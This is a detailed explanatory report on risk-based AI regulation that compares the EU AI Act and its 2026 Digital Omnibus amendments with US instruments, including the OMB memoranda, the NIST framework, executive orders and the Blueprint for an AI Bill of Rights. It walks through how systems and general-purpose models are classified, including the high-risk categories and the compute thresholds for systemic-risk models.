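# Risk-based AI regulation in the EU AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and US federal risk-management policy

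## The instruments, their legal force and their dates

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes stricter legal duties on products and uses that pose greater risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A company that sells a spam filter may have no duties beyond ordinary law, while one that sells software for ranking job applicants may have to test it, document it and make sure a person can oversee it. Legislators ban a few uses outright. The European Union put this approach into binding law with its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. The United States has no federal statute of that breadth. Its federal policy consists of presidential orders, rules that the White House budget office writes for government agencies, and guidance that companies may follow or ignore. Documents that share most of their vocabulary can therefore have entirely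 different consequences for a company that disregards them.

### Product safety and risk management

The AI Act descends from European product-safety law, which covers toys, cars and medical devices. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart". Under product-safety law, the legislator sets requirements that a product must meet before it can be sold. The manufacturer states what the product is for and checks it against the requirements, though for some products an outside body must do the checking. Standards organisations write detailed technical standards, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to have met the legal requirements. Public authorities then monitor the market and can order dangerous products to be withdrawn. The AI Act applies much the same steps to AI, with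 heavier requirements where the risk is higher.

Like product-safety law generally, the AI Act also has a commercial purpose. Once a product meets the common rules, its maker can sell it in every member state. Smuha identifies two motives for the Act, the fear that national AI laws would diverge and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Member states may not add restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them to, so for many purposes it sets the maximum requirements as well as the minimum. Product-safety law suits the protection of rights less well than it suits trade. A laboratory can measure whether the paint on a toy is toxic, but whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends on who applies, what the employer does with the scores and what one means by fair.

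The other origin of risk-based rules is risk management within organisations. Managers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each risk is, decide which risks to accept, make someone responsible for the rest, and review the risks later. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a version of this process for information technology. Units keep registers of their risks, which are used to build a single risk profile for the whole enterprise, overseen by senior leaders. Two terms from this tradition recur in AI policy. Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims, and risk tolerance is how far it will let a particular risk run before it acts.

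The two traditions differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under product-safety law, the legislator decides, at least in outline, and a seller who does not accept that limit cannot sell the product. In organisational risk management, each organisation decides for itself, so two companies could follow the same process with equal care and one could release a system that the other would hold back.

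US rules for federal agencies fall between the EU AI Act and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Agencies judge the risks of their own AI, but they must carry out a minimum set of practices and stop using any system that cannot meet them.

### Whom each instrument binds

As an EU regulation, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) binds companies and public bodies directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the first draft in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the final text is dated 13 June 2024. Smuha notes that the Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and organisations outside the EU that run a system whose output people use inside it. A recruiter in New York that uses AI to rank candidates for an office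 in Paris could therefore fall within the Act's scope.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 text in July 2026, so the 2024 text alone is now out of date on several points. The new regulation also binds companies directly. According to the summary that accompanies the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and reduces the paperwork for smaller companies. The duties were postponed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

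A US executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It draws on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President, and a successor can revoke it unilaterally. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order affects companies only indirectly, through the requirements that existing law allows agencies to impose on them.

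The current order on the most capable models is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets deadlines for several departments and directs them to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers show certain models to the government before release. Under section 3, that part of the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, and section 5 gives private parties no right to enforce the order in court.

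Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the government's budget and internal management, also bind federal agencies. Several deal with AI, and the two main ones on agencies' own use of it were issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes both as centred on a single category, "high-impact AI", which needs extra care because it could affect people's rights or safety.

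M-25-21 applies to independent regulators as well as other agencies, but not to AI that forms part of a national security system. A footnote limits it to the agencies' own use of AI and states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a citizen wronged by an agency's system cannot rely on the memorandum alone. Suppliers can still take on obligations through their contracts, because M-25-22 makes agencies include the required risk practices in contracts for high-impact uses.

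These memoranda have a firmer legal basis than an executive order alone would give them. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, list three sources for OMB's task: a 2020 statute, a 2022 statute and Executive Order 14110. The order was revoked, but Congress still required such guidance, and the Trump administration replaced the Biden memorandum of March 2024 when it might otherwise have tried to do without one. Friedler and Selbst find two large changes in the replacement, which turns more explicitly to risk regulation and gives bias and equity a lower priority. Most of the structure survived, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI.

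NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes technical guidance and measurement standards. In 2020 Congress told it to produce a voluntary AI risk-management framework for organisations of any size and in any sector, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework belongs to the organisational tradition. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software engineers, describes it as a process for managing risk, without a fixed set of controls. A company cannot violate the framework as it can the AI Act, though a contract or another law may give it legal force by referring to it.

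NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment on 9 December 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence" but refers to the same technology as "AI". President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but some agencies have kept the old one.

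The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* has the weakest legal status of these instruments, although its title suggests the opposite. It is a white paper that, according to its legal disclaimer, is non-binding, is not US government policy, and does not require the public or federal agencies to comply with its principles.

The Blueprint had no legal force, but Friedler and Selbst argue that it fed directly into the first OMB memorandum, so that its principles from 2022 became requirements for agencies in 2024. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so the account is well informed but not entirely impartial. Readers can check its side-by-side comparison of the two documents' wording for themselves.

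### One hiring tool and the companies behind it

The AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does with AI. Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model that can summarise, translate, write code and do many other tasks. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it under its own brand. An employer buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview.

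The laboratory's product is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks competently and form part of many different systems. The software firm's product is an AI system. The Act's definition, which Smuha reproduces, requires the system to infer from the input it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system is the finished product that people use, with its interface, instructions and stated purpose, and the model is a component inside it.

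A provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. The employer is a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for work. Someone who tries the same tool for amusement is not a deployer, and neither is the applicant whose CV it processes.

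These roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold several. If the laboratory also sells a chatbot that runs on its model, it is the provider of both a model and a system. An employer that commissions a screening tool and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. Companies sometimes have reason to dispute their role, because the provider of a high-risk system must do most of the compliance work. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk systems.

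The 2021 draft of the AI Act covered only AI systems. Legislators added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Rules based on intended use suit a CV-screening tool, but a model that can serve thousands of uses has no single purpose that could determine its risk category. The final Act therefore regulates these models separately from the systems that others build on them.

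If a private company in the United States used the same tool, none of the US instruments described above would oblige it or either of its suppliers to do anything about the tool, though anti-discrimination law and other general statutes would still apply. The company and its suppliers could all adopt the NIST framework, which addresses everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. If the employer were a federal agency, M-25-21 would bind it. A ranking that is a principal basis for hiring decisions would probably count as high-impact AI, and the software firm would then be subject to the required practices through its contract.

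American definitions of AI also differ from document to document. NIST's is close to the EU's, since NIST adapted it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Blueprint covers the broader category of "automated systems". The OMB memoranda take their definition from a 2018 defence statute and add that no system is too simple to qualify as AI. Friedler and Selbst point out that this matters because a person's care may depend on a simple system. They give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which sorts patients by risk with logistic regression, a statistical method far older and simpler than a language model.

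### Dates

An EU regulation becomes part of the law on the day it enters into force, but its duties can begin to apply later. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and required almost nothing of companies at first. Its duties begin to apply in stages, and the Omnibus changed the start dates of some of the later ones.

| Date | Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | The White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Nobody |
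| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Nobody |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues its first AI memorandum, M-24-10 | Federal agencies |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Nobody yet |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | – |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight prohibitions apply | Providers and deployers |
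| 3 April 2025 | OMB issues M-25-21, which replaces M-24-10, and M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and suppliers through contracts |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply | Providers of models |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may take part |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, after adoption on 8 July and publication on 24 July | Depends on the provision |
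| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Providers of models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material apply | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment | Mainly providers, also deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products already under safety law, such as medical devices | Mainly providers, also deployers |

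The amended Act lists banned practices in ten separate points, but the European Commission's overview lists nine because the Commission counts the two prohibitions of December 2026 as one.

In early December 2026, the laboratory already has duties for its model that the Commission can enforce. The software firm, whose hiring tool ranks the applicants, has another year before the high-risk requirements apply to it. The employer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened, but its specific duties as the deployer of a high-risk system also don't apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects unfair treatment must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

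## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use

The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators estimated this risk in advance for whole classes of use and wrote their conclusions into the law as lists. Companies therefore classify their systems mainly by checking these lists rather than calculating risk, and their own opinion of how dangerous a system is has little effect on its category.

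Summaries of the Act usually describe four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a remainder that people call minimal risk. The tiers overlap, since a high-risk system can have transparency duties too, so it is easier to treat classification as a series of questions:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
2. Is the system a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does the product need a third-party check (Article 6(1))?
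3. Does Annex III list the system's intended purpose (Article 6(2))?
4. If so, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Whatever the answers so far, does Article 50 require someone to disclose that people are dealing with AI or with AI-generated content?

A system that falls under none of these provisions has no duties specific to its category. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50.

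The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest guide to the high-risk questions. It was published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the delay to how quickly the Omnibus passed. More than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded says the final version is due by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it needs to document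 its reasons, as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy points out.

### Banned practices

Article 5 now contains ten bans. Eight were in the original Act and legislators added two in July, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Most of the Act's original bans have conditions that narrow them considerably. The Act forbids systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It forbids social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment disproportionate to what they did. It also forbids using AI to predict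 that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but allows software that helps an investigator assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective facts.

The other four original bans concern faces, bodies and emotions. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Police may use facial recognition or other biometric data to identify people in public places in real time only when it is strictly necessary for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack.

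The Act still applies to almost all systems that fit one of these exceptions, and the European Commission expects most of them to be high-risk. For example, an emotion recognition system that an employer uses for safety reasons is high-risk rather than banned.

### The 2026 bans and general image generators

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Union refers in the Omnibus's explanatory recitals to "nudification" applications, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. The ban on intimate material doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, nudes that don't show an identifiable person, or edits such as changing the background of an existing intimate photograph.

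Drafting such a ban is awkward because the ability to make these pictures is not confined to the applications that advertise it. A ban on purpose-built applications alone would have left general image generators untouched however badly their makers guarded them. A ban on every system with the ability would have removed a large part of the market for image generation. Article 5(1a) takes a middle course, under which a provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

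- generating the material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Suppose a company sells an image generator for making advertisements. Users discover that they can upload a photograph of a colleague, ask for the clothes to become transparent, and get a realistic nude nearly every time. The company never intended this and may forbid it in its terms of service. But users can reproduce the output without altering the software, and after years of publicity about nudification, the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. Its position therefore depends entirely on its safeguards.

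The recitals give examples of such safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article's wording is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Recitals guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so a provider whose filter stops most attempts but not all can't yet be sure that it complies.

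When people download a model and run it themselves, the provider cannot watch how they use it. The recitals allow for this by tying corrective measures to how the provider releases the system, including as open source. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals is probably a significant technical modification, but it is less clear whether switching off a separate filter, which may take one line of code, would count.

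Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. A design agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards for legitimate work does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces such an image. A private person who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph for personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act, so that conduct is left to criminal law and other national rules.

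These two bans therefore work differently from the other eight. For a general image generator, they amount to a safety requirement, because the product is legal only with good safeguards. The provider cannot avoid these bans through how it describes its product, although much of the rest of the classification depends on that description.

### AI in regulated products

A system that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on toys and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks the product. According to a lawyers' summary on the Open Legal Blog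 Archive (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat this route as deliberately narrow.

The Omnibus narrowed the high-risk category further by changing the definition of a safety component. The European Union says it made the change because providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and because the category might spread further than the risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control does not qualify, and a component does not qualify merely because it is built into a regulated product.

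Despite the narrowing, legislators kept the older rule that a component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. Suppose a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein needs a third-party check. An AI module that records how often each ward uses the pump, so that the hospital can buy the right number, is not a safety component. A module that detects dangerous doses is one because its purpose is to prevent harm. A module that exists only to save battery power is also a safety component if its failure could stop the pump during treatment, even though saving power sounds like performance optimisation.

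The Omnibus made two other changes to this route. A product no longer counts if it needs a third-party check solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where only a small part of the AI Act applies and the sector's own legislation sets most of the requirements. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

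### The eight areas of Annex III

Most public debate about high-risk AI concerns Annex III, which covers stand-alone systems. It lists eight areas and the specific uses within each that are high-risk.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Certain uses in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
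| Education | Admissions, marking, deciding the right level of education, detecting forbidden behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of offending or of becoming a victim, profiling in investigations |
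| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment of travellers, help with visa and asylum applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections and referendums |

Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and its categories are more precisely defined than their headings suggest. Credit scoring is high-risk when it concerns a person but not a company, and the European Commission applies this exclusion even when the lender examines the finances of an owner who backs a company loan. Software that an accounting firm uses to detect money laundering is not on the list because the firm is complying with its own legal duty, not acting for the police. A gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph performs verification, which Annex III excludes. If the gate also searches a criminal database for the face, it performs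 remote biometric identification and is high-risk.

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight exempted a system, almost any provider could avoid the requirements by adding a token human approval step.

The Act's definition of risk matters most directly when the Commission wants to change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7 requires it to weigh the probability of harm, using criteria such as how widely people use the system and whether it has already caused harm. It must also weigh severity, including how many people a failure would affect, whether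 they can opt out, how much less power they have than the organisation using the system, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The Commission must consider the system's benefits as well. Adding a ninth area would require an amendment to the Act, so a dangerous use that nobody foresaw and that falls outside these areas could remain outside the high-risk category for years.

### The exemption, and why profiling defeats it

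Some software does a listed job in name only. Annex III covers recruitment, for example, and a program that emails applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived is part of recruitment. Article 6(3) therefore lets the provider of an Annex III system treat it as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
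- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the case; or
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

All four are meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision about anyone. The European Commission does not extend them to systems that make value judgements. A program that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but one that labels the same documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the labels will influence the official who reads them. A provider also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the Commission assesses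 the combination as a whole. The same applies to several AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act borrows the term from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, performance at work or likely behaviour. Estimating from a CV how well someone would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be, since it need not involve any judgement or prediction. The Act does not explain why profiling is decisive, but it is probably because the exemption is for systems that contribute nothing of substance to a decision about a person. A profile is already a judgement about that person, and the people making the decision are likely to act on it.

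The rule also protects people whom the system is not officially meant to assess. The European Commission describes a program that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its earlier pattern. Such a program would normally fit the condition on patterns in past decisions. But if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, it profiles them, and the provider loses the exemption.

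A provider that relies on Article 6(3) decides for itself that the conditions hold. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to an authority on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The database entry does not include the full assessment. The Omnibus kept all three duties but removed two items from the entry, which the European Union describes as a more proportionate way to register systems that pose no significant risk.

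### Transparency, and the remainder

Article 50 covers systems that interact with people and systems that generate synthetic content, whether or not they are high-risk. Its coverage depends less on a system's sector than on how the public encounters it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Omnibus did not change the duty to disclose AI interactions, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

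Spam filters, computer-game opponents and programs that forecast a shop's sales normally fall into none of the categories for which the Act sets specific rules. The Act's general duty regarding staff's understanding of AI still applies, as does ordinary law.

### A chatbot, a CV-ranking tool and a CV formatter

The earlier example of the laboratory, the software firm and the employer can be extended to show how the Act may classify systems built on the same model differently. Suppose three products run on the laboratory's model: the laboratory's general chatbot, the software firm's tool for ranking applicants, and a simple program that converts CVs into a standard layout.

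The ranking tool is the easiest to classify. It is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment, and the European Commission lists scoring and ranking candidates as examples of high-risk use. The exemption doesn't apply, both because a ranking is a value judgement and because the tool profiles people by evaluating their skills and experience from their personal data. The employer's staff can override the ranking, but this doesn't change the classification because the ranking is still a main input to their decision.

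The formatter is also used in recruitment, so its provider must start from Annex III too. If the program only changes file formats, or translates degrees from different countries into standard categories without giving any of them more weight, the Commission regards its work as a preparatory task. The program is then exempt from high-risk classification, but its provider must document and register it. Adding a suitability score out of ten would make it high-risk. A similar program that applicants use to improve their own CVs falls outside Annex III if nobody else sees its advice.

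Some of the draft's distinctions between recruitment tools look hard to maintain. It exempts software that organises CVs into a searchable database, but classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that gives recruiters a shortlist of profiles matching criteria they enter, such as years of experience. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a list of matching profiles, and a modern search function will usually put the best matches first. The provider of such a database would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

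The chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify. It is not part of a regulated product, and it does not fall under Article 5, provided that it has adequate safeguards if it can make images. Article 50 applies because it interacts with people. Whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A general chatbot is intended for almost any use. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable, and the system is therefore high-risk.

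On that reading, many general chatbots would be high-risk unless their providers clearly ruled out hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and every other listed use in all their materials. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements showed a manager comparing job applicants. A provider that ruled out every listed use would have transparency duties for its chatbot but no high-risk duties. An employer that turned the chatbot into a CV-ranking tool anyway could take on the duties of a provider.

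### Declared purposes and open-ended models

The three products could contain the same model and differ only in their instructions, interface and marketing. Classifying single-purpose software by its intended use is sensible because an authority can check, for example, an exam-marking program against its description. The risk also comes from the use, since a model that summarises documents is harmless in one office and can lead to someone losing their job in another.

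Sorting by intended use suits general-purpose systems much less well, because the provider's description determines the system's category without limiting what the system can do. Two equally capable chatbots could end up in different tiers because one company worded its website more carefully. The draft guidelines address this by taking into account the whole presentation of a product, but that mostly means providers have to word all their materials carefully. A provider that consistently excludes every listed use satisfies the guidelines, even if it has good reason to think that some customers will ignore the exclusion.

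The draft is also somewhat at odds with the Act. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. The Commission would count foreseeable uses as intended where the provider has said nothing consistent about them. This is a reasonable way to stop companies from benefiting from vagueness, but a provider could argue in court that it replaces the purpose the company specified with one the regulator inferred. The status of general chatbots will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules on the point.

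The December 2026 bans depend instead on what a system can foreseeably produce and how well its provider has prevented it. Extending that test to all of Annex III would fit chatbots better, but it would be hard to apply. A nude image of a real person is fairly easy to recognise, and a filter can block it. But a request to compare two people's work experience might come from a recruiter, a biographer or one of the two people, and a chatbot often cannot tell which.

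### The charge of loopholes

Critics usually complain that Article 6(3) lets providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. No authority approves an exemption in advance, and a provider that wrongly claims one saves the whole cost of compliance unless somebody notices. The European Commission says that meeting one of the four conditions is sufficient "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". It partly answers the complaint by insisting that authorities read the conditions narrowly. Market surveillance authorities can also reclassify a system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But these checks happen after the system is on the market, when it may already have affected people.

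The European Commission defends the exemption by arguing that a short high-risk list spares most systems in the eight areas an unnecessary burden, and its recruitment examples support this. Without the exemption, programs that schedule interviews, or that confirm with the bar association that an applicant is a qualified lawyer, would face the same requirements as a program that decides whom to interview. This is a good argument for having an exemption, but not for letting providers decide whether it applies to their own systems. Legislators could have kept the same four conditions and required an authority to confirm each claim, but this would have delayed companies and created a good deal of work for authorities that were not ready in time even for the existing rules.

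The burden depends on how many systems fall into the high-risk tier, which is not yet known. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the high-risk rules will probably affect far more organisations than the bans or the rules on general-purpose models. Once the rules for Annex III apply in December 2027, the EU database should show how many providers claim the exemption, but not how many avoid Annex III by declaring a purpose just outside its list. A provider that claims the exemption has to document and register its system. Declaring a purpose outside the list requires neither, so this way of avoiding the high-risk rules takes less work and is harder for an authority to detect.

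## How the EU AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by what they can do, because products built on a model can inherit its abilities. If a hundred firms build products on a language model that can give competent help with a cyberattack, many of those products can give it too, whatever purposes the firms declare. Few of the firms could remove the ability, because they did not train the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

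The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build. Neither definition gives a company anything to measure. In practice, classification starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

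### What counts as a general-purpose model

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for applying it. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model that has it can communicate, store knowledge and reason.

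The figure of 10²³ is roughly the amount of computation developers use to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm comparison, shows that the Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several small models in its reference set were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

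A model's training compute depends on the amount of text it is trained on as well as its size. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below 10²³ is general-purpose if it can do many different things well. The definition also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the European Commission treats internal use as release if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

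### The 10²⁵ presumption

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models.

For many language models, a provider can estimate compute with one multiplication:

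compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the model.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
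| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active for each token, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are now sparse and route each token through a small part of the network, so only that part counts in the calculation. A sparse model can therefore be ten times larger than a dense one and still use half the compute.

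The 100-billion-parameter model, at an estimated 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is close to the threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is within 30 per cent of the true figure, and 30 per cent more would be 1.17 × 10²⁵. The multiplication also covers only the main training run, while the legal total includes all compute used to improve the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating private synthetic data. A provider that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Another 10²⁴ FLOP of such work would bring this model to the threshold.

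Providers do not have to include in the total any compute used for model evaluations, red-teaming, or failed experiments whose only result was what the researchers learned. They also do not count the compute used to train a "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in one example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three weeks.

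### Modifying someone else's model

When a laboratory fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model and counts the extra compute toward that model's total. The Act does not specify when another company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider. The Commission has proposed that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

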